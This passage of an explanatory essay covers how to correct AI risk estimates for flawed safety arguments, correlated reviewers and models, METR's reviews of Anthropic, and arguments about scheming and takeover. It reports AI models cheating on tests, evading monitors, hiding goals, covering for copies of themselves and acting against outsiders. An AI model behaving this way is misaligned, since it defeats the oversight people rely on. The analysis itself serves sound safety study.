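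One of the last two descriptions best fits a company racing to release a new AI model. But the suggestion depends on a thorough calculation of the known risks, which no AI developer has. Also, most of the data come from rockets, which fail often enough for engineers to learn from the failures.

The corrections also differ in form, because Benjamin and colleagues multiply the stated risk while Ord and colleagues add to it. Adding four times the known risk multiplies it by five, so a stated 1 in 10,000 becomes 1 in 2,000, and a stated 1 in a million becomes 1 in 200,000. For the same two stated risks, Ord and colleagues' formula gives about 1 in 900 and 1 in 1,000, assuming a 10% chance that the argument fails and a 1 in 100 risk if it does.

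Multiplying makes sense if whatever keeps the known risks low also keeps the unknown ones low. Benjamin and colleagues give the example of NASA, which after losing Columbia began photographing each shuttle in orbit to look for damage from foam. The photographs would also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. In many arguments about AI, however, the low figure depends on one premise, such as that a model cannot hide its goals. If that premise is false, the figure is no evidence of how large the risk is, and adding is the better method.

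### Proofs with false assumptions

These problems may also affect mathematical proofs about computer programs, even when another program has checked every step. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three systems that had such proofs. All three keep copies of data on several computers and are designed to keep those copies the same even when messages are lost or a machine crashes.

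They found 16 bugs, at least four in each system. None was in the part that the proofs covered, although the team searched there specifically and spent more than eight months on the project. Similar systems without proofs have many bugs in that part, so the proofs had worked. Eleven bugs were in the thin layer of code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. One server's code, for instance, relied on each message arriving all at once, and the server crashed if it received half. Two bugs were in the specification, the statement of what the developers wanted to prove, or in tests of it. The other three were in the tools that check the proof, and two of those could lead the tools to approve an incorrect program.

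In Ord's terms, the model failed even though the calculation was almost perfect, so better proofs would not have helped. The team tested the assumptions by building tests for the connecting code and the tools, and these caught 13 of the 16 bugs.

The study covered only three research prototypes, and many of the bugs needed unusual conditions to cause trouble, so the results don't show that verified software always fails. But the location of the bugs is relevant to AI safety cases. They were in a few hundred lines of code at the boundary between what the proof covered and the outside world, and a safety case for an AI model is similarly weakest where it relies on test results to represent real use.

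### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Mathematicians sometimes build on unproved assumptions, and in October 2026 one of the most widely used, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false. It concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has *n* on/off switches and a list of conditions such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 9 is on". The task is to decide whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying all the settings takes about 2ⁿ steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that no method can do fundamentally better, meaning that every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the hardest cases, for some fixed *c* above zero.

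OpenAI's model found a method that breaks this limit. Its exponent grows roughly as *n* × log log *n* ÷ √(log *n*), which shrinks as a fraction of *n* as the puzzles get larger. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes another method, which one of the company's models found. Both companies released computer-checked proofs. Two researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler refutation a month later. This suggests that the main obstacle for 27 years had been thinking of the right approach.

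In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow lists some of the results that depended on the hypothesis. Many had the form "if the hypothesis is true, then this other problem is hard too". Those theorems are still correct, but they no longer give a reason to think the other problems are hard. Fortnow notes that those problems may be hard anyway.

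Careful researchers always stated the condition, but it was easy to leave out. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow discusses Moshe Vardi's complaint about press reports that a well-known method for comparing two strings of text could not be improved. The result held only if a stronger version of the hypothesis was true. Leaving out that condition is the same mistake as reading *P*(*X* | *A*) as *P*(*X*).

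Fortnow wrote in the same post that nobody could be completely confident of such assumptions, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future. In about 2024, Gasarch wrote a note describing the hypothesis as "widely believed". He published the note in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), after the hypothesis had been refuted. One of his reasons was that many people had worked on such problems without success, though he admitted that this was not mathematical evidence.

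Numerical estimates were rarer, but Ryan Williams, another leading researcher, published a list of them, which Computational Complexity (2018) discusses. He gave a 20% probability to P = NP, the claim that every puzzle whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false if P = NP, so he could not consistently have given the hypothesis more than 80%. Fortnow thought the probability that P = NP was close to zero.

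Gasarch's note covered three assumptions of this kind, and AI refuted all three. AI also proved a fourth that he had favoured, so he scored himself one out of four. That record is poor, but it is misleading because it includes only questions that AI managed to settle. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had solved fewer than 10% of the problems given to them in the release that month.

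Some of the assumptions were also nearly right. Gasarch had believed that no method could search a list of *n* numbers for three that add up to zero in many fewer than *n*² steps. The new method takes about *n*^1.9992 steps, which saves roughly 1% of the steps for a list of a million numbers, if the methods are otherwise equal. The new method for 3-SAT is even less useful. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and conditions, far more than any computer could hold.

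So experts can share a false assumption for decades and suffer little practical harm. Anyone who used the hypothesis to predict that large 3-SAT puzzles would stay hard in practice would have been right, even though their argument failed. The fallback probability was low because people had separate evidence from years of trying to solve such puzzles on real computers.

### Where the fallback probability comes from

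No comparable experience exists for a new AI model, and Ord and colleagues concede that the fallback probability is the hardest part of their formula to estimate. Some specialists doubt that it is worth trying, including Derbyshire, Önkal and Aven (2025), who argue in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* that risk assessment should go beyond probability and teach people to expect surprises. That is sensible advice for planning, but a developer that releases a model still acts as if the fallback probability were low enough. Others can challenge that judgement more easily if the developer writes it down.

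A natural starting point is the risk we would estimate without the argument. Suppose developers have released 20 comparable models and none has caused a catastrophe. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule gives the chance of a first failure after *n* successes as 1 ÷ (*n* + 2), which here is 1 in 22. To reach 1 in 100 from the record alone, we would need 98 safe models. The rule treats every possible failure rate as equally likely beforehand, which overstates the risk for most products. But earlier models were weaker, so their record may understate the risk of a new one. The estimate could therefore be far off in either direction, but a developer who wants to use 1 in 100,000 clearly needs more than a good record.

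It also helps to ask how the argument might have failed. Suppose the 10% chance of failure in the first example breaks down like this:

| Kind of failure | Probability | Risk if it has happened | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip in the calculation | 6% | 1 in 5,000 | 0.000012 |
| Poor model of how people use the system | 3% | 1 in 500 | 0.00006 |
| Wrong theory of what training produces | 1% | 1 in 10 | 0.001 |

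The contributions add up to about 0.0011, so the average fallback probability is about 1 in 100, as before. Nearly all of that total comes from the least likely kind of failure. A reviewer who checked all the arithmetic would remove more than half of the ways the argument could fail, but only about 1% of the risk.

When an argument also predicts milder and more common accidents, Ord and colleagues suggest checking those predictions against what happens. For example, a developer could say in advance how often it expects its agents to take unsanctioned actions against outsiders. In AISI's tests, agents did this in 10 of 122 runs. A developer whose argument had implied a rate of 1 in 10,000 would have had good reason to doubt the argument, even though no catastrophe had occurred.

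### Counting the same doubt twice

The correction is easy to misuse if the experts have already allowed for being wrong. Suppose a developer adds 1 in 1,000 to its risk estimate for threats that nobody has listed. If a reader then adds another 1 in 1,000 because the list might be incomplete, they count the same doubt twice, doubling the amount added for it. Anthropic's August rating already reflects the company's reduced trust in its argument, so applying the whole correction to that rating would repeat part of Anthropic's own adjustment.

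To avoid this, the reader can ask whether the stated figure already includes some doubt about the argument. It does if the experts would give a lower figure on learning for certain that their argument was sound. The reader should then correct only for failures that the experts have not included. An argument can allow for mistakes in its parts, as the LHC study did, but Ord and colleagues point out that it can never fully allow for a mistake in itself.

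The opposite error makes the risk look too small. A developer might defend a low fallback probability by pointing to its monitoring, even though the argument has failed because models can hide their actions from monitors. Anything that fails with the argument cannot support a low fallback probability. This excludes much of what Anthropic could cite, since most of its claims become weaker if models have strong covert capabilities.

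### Can doubt inflate any risk?

Critics worry that the method would rule out even dropping a pencil, because nobody can show with complete certainty that this won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do so, and that holding on to it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two tiny risks cancel out. This reply does not apply to a new AI model, because people can describe many ways in which releasing one might cause a catastrophe and far fewer in which delaying the release by a month would.

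Doubt about an argument should raise a risk estimate only if we have some reason to think that the harm would be more likely if the argument failed. For example, in a lottery with 10 million tickets and one prize, each ticket has a 1 in 10 million chance of winning. Suppose we think there is a 1% chance that the draw is rigged. A rigged draw still has only one winner, so if we have no idea who rigged it, our ticket's chance is still 1 in 10 million. The fallback probability equals the original figure, so the correction leaves the estimate unchanged.

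There is also a ceiling. The fallback probability cannot be more than 1, so

*P*(*X*) ≤ *P*(*X* | *A*) + *P*(not *A*)

Someone who is 99% sure of an argument can therefore add at most one percentage point to its figure, however frightening the alternative.

One percentage point can still matter enormously when the possible harm is huge. This invites the objection, known as "Pascal's mugging", that if tiny probabilities count, anyone could justify forbidding anything by describing a terrible enough outcome. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the objection is irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. That is a fair reply to someone who wants to ignore the subject, but it is less useful for a particular model with a good safety case, where most of the estimated risk may come from a fallback probability that somebody has more or less guessed. A critic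 who proposes a high fallback probability should have to defend it with the same kind of evidence as a developer who proposes a low one.

The method also applies to itself, since Ord and colleagues could have made a mistake. They give the example of experts who put a risk at 1 in a billion and a reader who corrects it to 1 in a million. If there is a 90% chance that the reader was wrong to correct it at all, the estimate becomes

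0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

This is still about 100 times the experts' figure. A sceptic who wants to keep the original estimate has to be almost certain that the correction is mistaken, and few arguments in philosophy justify that much confidence.

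## Do several arguments or reviewers help if they share assumptions?

A developer who doubts one safety argument can add a second or ask someone else to check the first. Either step helps less if the arguments, or the reviewers, would go wrong for the same reasons.

Suppose three arguments support the claim that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of having failed. If they fail independently, all three fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now suppose that all three rely on one assumption, such as that the model cannot recognise a test, and that this assumption has a 5% chance of being false. It accounts for half of each argument's failures. The other half come from separate faults, which each argument has about 5.3% of the time when the shared assumption is true. The probability that all three fail is then

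0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

or about 50 times the figure for independent arguments.

| Number of arguments | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5% |

The developer can't bring the chance that all the arguments fail below 5% by adding more that rely on the same assumption. Adding one that doesn't rely on it can lower that chance, even if the new argument is fairly weak. If it fails 20% of the time for unrelated reasons, adding it to the other three cuts the chance that they all fail from 5% to 1%.

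### Arguments with two legs

Safety engineers call a case with two separate lines of support a two-legged argument. British nuclear regulators ask for something like it when software protects a reactor. One leg is evidence that the developers built the software well, and the other is an independent check of the finished product. In *Multi-legged arguments* (2003), Robin Bloomfield and Bev Littlewood compared using two legs to fitting two different safety systems in case one breaks, and warned that two legs, like two systems, may not fail independently.

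In 2007, Littlewood and David Wright analysed an idealised example of an argument with two legs, or lines of evidence. One leg was a run of tests without a failure, and the other was a mathematical check of the software against its specification. Each leg had its own weak assumption. The testing leg, for instance, assumed that the testers could recognise a failure. With plausible numbers, adding the second leg cut the doubt about the claim to a third. This helped, but much less than people might expect from multiplying two small probabilities.

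Littlewood and Wright also found that a second leg can lower confidence even when its evidence is entirely favourable, though they took no position on how often this happens with real systems. Suppose a working grader passes a safe model 80% of the time and an unsafe one 1% of the time, but there is a 10% chance that the grader is broken and passes everything. Starting from even odds, one pass raises the probability that the model is safe to 88%. A second pass, on fresh tests with the same grader, lowers it to 87%. A working grader would quite often fail even a safe model at least once across two rounds of tests, so two passes make it more likely that the grader is broken.

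The three claims about dangerous goals in Anthropic's February report are argument legs of this kind. They are not fully independent, because most of the evidence for them is weaker if models can hide their goals.

### Programs that failed together

The best-known test of independence comes from software. Some engineers hoped to make programs very reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and using the output that most versions agreed on. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this approach in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that determines whether radar data justify launching an interceptor missile, and Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random inputs.

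Most of the 27 versions were very good, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more versions failed together. If the failures had been independent, the versions' individual failure rates would have led to only about 130 such inputs. On two inputs, eight versions failed.

Voting still helped. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that a majority vote among three randomly chosen versions would fail about 19 times less often than a single version. If failures had been independent, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold. Supporters of the technique objected to how the students had worked, but few engineers since have been willing to assume independence without evidence.

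Some of the students had made the same logical mistake. Others had made different mistakes that happened to matter on the same awkward inputs. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already explained in 1985 why this should be expected even of teams that never speak to each other. Let *θ* be the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on a given input. It is higher for hard inputs than for easy ones. Two separately written programs then both fail with probability

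E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*)

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. Independence gives only the first part. If nine inputs in ten are easy, with a 1% chance of failure, and the tenth is hard, with a 50% chance, the average failure rate is 5.9%. Squaring this gives 0.35%, but the true rate of joint failure is 2.5%, about seven times higher.

Two reviewers with no contact and no common employer or teachers may still miss the same threat because it is hard to see. Littlewood and Douglas Miller later showed that if two teams use different methods, the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which can be zero or even negative when what is hard for one method is easy for the other. A reviewer who uses a different method is therefore more useful than one who only works separately.

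### Assumptions that nobody can see

The philosopher Helen Longino gave the standard account of how this applies to a scientific community in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and later work. She starts from the point that data support a hypothesis only given background assumptions. For example, archaeologists who assume that men's hunting drove human evolution take chipped stones found near early human remains as evidence of hunting, while those who assume that women's gathering drove it take the same stones as tools for digging up and preparing plants. They can't tell from the stones which assumption is right.

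A scientist who holds an assumption alone will soon have to defend it. When everyone in the field holds it, nobody asks, and the step from stones to hunting looks like plain observation. Longino concluded that criticism has to come from people who do not share the assumption, and that a community needs four things before such criticism can work:

- recognised places in which to publish criticism
- a willingness to change beliefs in response to it
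- some public standards that critics and authors both accept
- enough equality of intellectual authority that power alone does not decide who gets heard

The last condition is the hardest to apply because a community also needs to ignore uninformed people, and it may mistake an outsider's unfamiliar objection for ignorance.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues examined the field's online forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. In their account, a community built around effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and concern for the very long-term future recruited its own members, funded them and judged their work, so that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforced each other. This critical, qualitative study of the field as it stood by early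 2024 gives reason to expect shared assumptions, but it doesn't show that any of them is false or measure how often members make the same mistakes.

The field has since drawn in other people, including the safety engineers at York, but it remains largely separate from AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies harms such as discrimination. In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller counted collaborations in 6,442 conference papers. More than 80% of the collaborations were within one field or the other.

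### The terms on which METR reviews Anthropic

METR has published more outside reviews of a developer's safety arguments than anyone else. Its access to Anthropic has grown, and Anthropic's control over what METR may publish has changed.

| Published | Subject | What METR could use | Anthropic's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted drafts, written answers, an interview with one employee | Review before publication; no changes |
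| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, answers to more than two dozen questions | Veto and redaction; one point reworded |
| May 2026 | Automated research, February report | Unpublished supplement, survey questions | Veto and redaction; nothing removed |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment, August report | The internal version of the report only | Veto and redaction; nothing removed |
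| 5 November 2026 | Automated research, August report | Private version of the report and extensive other data | Redaction, which METR may disclose |

A company's veto over a review matters even if the company never uses it. Readers of a favourable review cannot rule out that the company blocked a worse one, and reviewers may soften their conclusions to avoid a veto. METR found no such pressure in 2025, when it changed none of its own conclusions as a result of Anthropic's check.

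Anthropic announced broader terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), giving a METR team access like an employee's. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analyses.

Giving reviewers more access has not given the public more evidence. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, and removing the evidence might even be a safety measure. But METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore get METR's interpretation as well as Anthropic's, but can't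 examine the evidence to form their own.

### What METR found

METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in 2025 and in both reviews of the February report. Its disagreements were about the reasons for that conclusion, including some of the assumptions.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it wanted to make. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing down thoughts about deception. Such a penalty could teach a model to leave those thoughts out, so that its written reasoning would look innocent whatever it was doing. Anthropic first replied that training pressure on the written reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. Checking whether the argument's conclusion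 followed from its premises could not have revealed this mistake.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) disputed that Opus 4.5's good behaviour gave strong assurance about Opus 4.6. Based on private information about training, the reviewers thought the two models differed too much. They also objected that Anthropic had looked for the origins of misalignment mainly in reinforcement learning, where the model practises on scored tasks, when misalignment might arise earlier in training. They thought Opus 4.6 could probably recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, so they marked themselves "uncertain" about the claim that it was very unlikely to be able to hide its goals from the assessment.

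METR had some evidence of its own from measuring what the models could do. It found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, but it used different infrastructure and ways of detecting cheating for the two models. Preliminary tests also suggested that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitors when its written reasoning was switched off.

METR still accepted that the risk was very low, and said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Nobody then knew about the January break-in by an early version of the model, which happened during a test, not in public use. Both organisations relied partly on the absence of reported trouble, so a reader who treated their conclusions as independent would have counted that absence twice.

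METR was harsher about automated research. Anthropic had reported that none of the 16 staff in its survey thought Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that five of the 16 had at first given a different answer. After Anthropic contacted them, four changed their answers and one never answered the question directly. The lowest probability respondents could choose was "less than 50%", so even a unanimous result would have been compatible with a 49% chance.

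METR also challenged the threat model. Anthropic had argued that the AI model could not fully automate AI research, and treated this as enough. But AI that ran every experiment while people chose the direction could still speed up progress enormously. METR therefore rejected Anthropic's argument and agreed with its conclusion only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests and months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported such automation.

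By November, the two organisations had begun to disagree on one conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Is METR independent enough?

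Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, Anthropic can revoke METR's access at will, and the two organisations are too close socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw from the audit.

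These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator. But saying that its reviews contain no information would be too strong, since METR corrected Anthropic on the training pressure and on the survey. A reviewer who only wanted to please the company would have let both points pass.

Conflicts of interest and shared assumptions also need different remedies. Anthropic asks that evaluators be expert, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. That should make it easier for them to report bad news, but it doesn't help with a danger that neither they nor Anthropic would recognise. Requiring expertise in testing frontier models may also narrow the choice to people who learned the subject from the same papers. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face, which would bring the unusual experience of having been attacked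 by AI agents under test.

METR's reviews meet some of Longino's conditions better than others. They are public, and Anthropic has responded to them. Revisions in March 2026 led METR to drop two significant objections and six minor ones. Common standards are harder to find. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra points out that companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" when nobody has settled how to measure whether a system would try to escape human control. Without such standards, a reviewer's agreement depends heavily on judgement, which is where a shared background has the most influence. Authority is also unequal, because Anthropic still decides what METR's readers may see.

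### The outsiders who reviewed DeepMind

Barrett and colleagues, who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case, had nearly the opposite strengths. They were six people working about one day a week for three months. DeepMind clarified its top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise gave them little. Unlike METR with Anthropic, they could not check the company's data, nor could they find out whether it had used the case in deciding to deploy the model.

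The reviewers spent much of their time on the premises. Each member first read the case alone and noted concerns, which reduces the chance that the first speaker sets everyone's agenda. The team then worked out its own list of ways the model could cause severe harm, looking especially for any that did not require stealth and situational awareness, which DeepMind had treated as necessary. The list included harm from ordinary unreliability and from staff relying on AI so much that safety work decays without any sabotage. Barrett and colleagues recommend that every reviewer do such an analysis and compare it with the developer's. The team also wrote countercases arguing that the system was unsafe.

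One of the six was Robin Bloomfield, who had studied two-legged arguments, and the team's methods came from railways, cars and reactors. Bringing in outsiders with different methods is close to what Littlewood and Miller's result supports. The outsiders may have missed problems that are obvious to anyone who trains language models, but METR's staff are less likely to miss those.

### Models that check models

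Developers increasingly use AI as a reviewer, because no human team can read millions of transcripts. Anthropic's August report includes about two pages of Claude's review of the risk assessment. A model may well notice a missing number or a step that does not follow. But the assessment also covers whether Claude models might be concealing something, and the reviewer belongs to that same family of models.

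Language models also often make the same unintentional mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

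Shashwat Goel and colleagues found a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), and showed that models acting as judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. Both studies relied largely on questions with known answers, and getting one of those wrong is a different sort of error from missing a subtle sabotage attempt. Some of the agreement between models may also come from misleading questions. Still, the results give us reason not to assume that a second model will catch what the first one missed.

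Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.5 to scan training tasks for Opus 4.6, and again to grade most of the tests in which Opus 4.6 might have covered up for a copy of itself. METR recommended using several different models for important reviews and having people check their verdicts. It also warned that a message that could trigger misbehaviour in one copy of a model might also affect a monitor built on the same model. A different company's model would probably avoid that failure, even if it made many of the same ordinary mistakes.

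### Which assumptions the reviewers tested

Together, these reviews tested much more than the arguments' logic. METR examined continuity, training and detection, sometimes with its own experiments. Barrett and colleagues challenged the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth.

The completeness of Anthropic's list of routes got the least attention. In both sabotage reviews, METR agreed that low risk through the listed routes means low risk overall, rated the reasoning "sufficient", and recorded no objection. It did question how Anthropic had assessed particular routes, and asked for an extra condition to cover other AI developers that might use Claude at scale. A few months later, the break-ins of summer 2026 did not fit the eight routes well. METR might have found this gap if it had drawn up its own list before reading Anthropic's, as the DeepMind reviewers did, though people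 who already know a field's standard threats may find it hard to make a list independent of them.

Comparing two reviewers' separate lists can also give a rough estimate of how many flaws both have missed. Suppose one finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. If they work independently, the second reviewer has caught half of the first one's flaws, so has probably caught about half of all the flaws. That makes about 30 in total, of which the two have found 25. But if the reviewers think alike, 14 of the 15 might be on both lists. The same calculation then gives a total of about 21, which is how many they have found, so the search looks complete. Close agreement between reviewers can therefore mean either that few flaws remain or that both are missing the same ones.

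A developer could estimate how independent its outside reviewers are by planting flaws in what they review. With their consent, it could give reviewers from several disciplines drafts in which it had replaced a sound premise with a false one, then count how often all of them missed the same flaw. METR similarly advised Anthropic to deliberately attack its own review processes, including its scan of training tasks.

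## Do arguments that AI is dangerous depend on shared assumptions too?

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI on human ratings and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened a series of three public lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals, and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He puts the chance of this at about 10% within a year, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026), and near 50% within three years if AI companies don't take proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026).

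Christiano used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, so forecasts like this come from much the same community as safety cases do. Anyone who trusts safety arguments less because their authors share assumptions should check arguments that AI is dangerous in the same way. Three of these arguments have been especially influential.

### Alignment that has to survive a jump in capability

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case that current alignment methods will fail. He set it out in a 2022 essay on the website of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. His case has four main premises:

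1. Developers align a model by watching it fail and correcting it, so they have to do this while the model is too weak to kill everyone.
2. They need the alignment to hold in a much more capable model, because a weak one could not stop somebody else from building a dangerous one.
3. A large rise in capability gives a model new options and new ways of thinking, so some problems appear only afterwards.
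4. A failure at that level is final, so nobody gets a second try.

Yudkowsky concludes that developers on their present course are almost certain to fail, but he doesn't think the problem is impossible. He writes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

Yudkowsky's premises strongly support the conclusion that good behaviour in weak models is poor evidence about strong ones. A physicist in 1785 similarly had little reason either to trust Newton's theory near the speed of light or to feel certain that it would fail there. To conclude that present methods are almost certain to fail, Yudkowsky also has to assume that the jump to strong models will bring many new problems and that these methods won't solve them.

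He offers a rough guess at how many. One of the problems is that a model may deceive its programmers. If we know nothing about the order in which problems appear, we should guess that deception comes about halfway, so about half of the problems appear after it. This gives the proportion of problems still to come, but the conclusion depends on their number. If there are ten and developers have a 90% chance of solving each in time, their chance of solving all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. With two problems, it is 81%. The calculation also treats the problems as independent, but one good idea, of the kind that fills Yudkowsky's imaginary textbook, might solve most of them together.

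Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher who was about to join Anthropic, responded in an essay on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Carlsmith accepts that a hugely powerful AI with slightly wrong long-term goals would create a world with almost no value for humans. But he thinks developers can aim for something easier, a model that follows instructions and refuses to go rogue, even if its inner workings are strange. Image classifiers also work in strange ways, and people can still rely on them for photographs unlike those they were trained on.

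Carlsmith adds that people worried about AI often try to "have the evidence both ways", counting bad behaviour in new situations as a sign that alignment is hard but not counting good behaviour as a sign that it is easy. He still thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on AIs that are smarter than us and have alien motives.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. This is a fair criticism of their confidence. But optimists face the same difficulty, because tests on weak models cannot settle whether strong ones will be safe.

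Another report, *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, is more explicit about its assumptions. It links the danger to AI that can do original science on the scale of the Manhattan Project. It argues that such an AI must pursue outcomes and keep learning, that training on behaviour leaves its goals imprecise, and that people will struggle to control it. The report presents each step as conditional on the earlier ones, and acknowledges that it probably contains mistakes that could change its conclusions dramatically. If five such steps each had a 90% chance of being right, given the earlier ones, the chance that all five were right would be 59%.

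The report's examples of such science include proving Fermat's Last Theorem. AI models have since done similar mathematics, such as the refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that OpenAI and Anthropic released in October 2026, without causing a catastrophe. This is some evidence against a close link between scientific ability and disaster, but it is limited because a proof does not require years of varied work in the outside world.

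### Counting the possible schemers

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers whether a model might behave well in training in order to gain power later. The counting argument for expecting this goes as follows:

1. A model that is not a schemer needs fairly specific goals to score well in training.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now helps with nearly all of them.
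3. So more of the possible models that score well are schemers.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

The last step works only if training is about equally likely to produce each of the possibilities counted. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which scheming deserves substantial weight because there are "lots of ways" for it to arise and nobody has explained why training would avoid them. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model somewhat above human level, trained by standard methods on long and varied real-world tasks, assuming the model has coherent goals and understands its own situation.

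In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn to add. There are 100 million ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 9,999, and their sums can take 19,999 values. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of these pairs. There are 19,999^99,999,008 ways to fill in the other answers, and only one is completely correct. Counting would lead us to expect the network to get nearly every new sum wrong, but networks like this do learn to add.

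Ordinary training somehow avoids bad solutions, though they certainly exist. Other researchers deliberately produced networks that did almost perfectly on their training data and no better than chance on new data.

Counting also requires a choice of what to count. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose we draw an equilateral triangle whose corners touch a circle, then draw a random straight line across the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose its two ends at random. It is 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through that point at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning here until we know how the line is drawn. Similarly, we can learn little from the share of possible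 goals that are friendly until we know how training selects goals.

Some readers replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the possible settings of a network instead of the functions it could learn. Many more settings produce simple functions than complicated ones, so counting settings correctly predicts that networks learn to add. It may still favour schemers, because many unwanted goals are at least as simple as the one developers intend. A schemer would also do well on new problems, since success would help it gain trust, so good performance on new problems doesn't show that a network isn't scheming.

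Another experiment from that discussion supports both sides a little, because training produced the wrong goal but a small change to the training corrected it. An AI played a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of each level, and it learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. When researchers moved the coin in a few per cent of the practice levels, the AI learned to collect it. However, this AI was far too simple to scheme.

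Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less". Carlsmith's figure is 250 times higher, though it applies only under his conditions. Refuting the counting argument cannot justify a figure as low as 0.1%, because it only removes one reason to expect scheming. Belrose and Pope also give separate reasons, including that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes gradually, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. But Betley's team trained a model to give misaligned answers only when a particular phrase appeared, so networks can learn sharp changes when the training data encourage them.

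### Why an AI might want power

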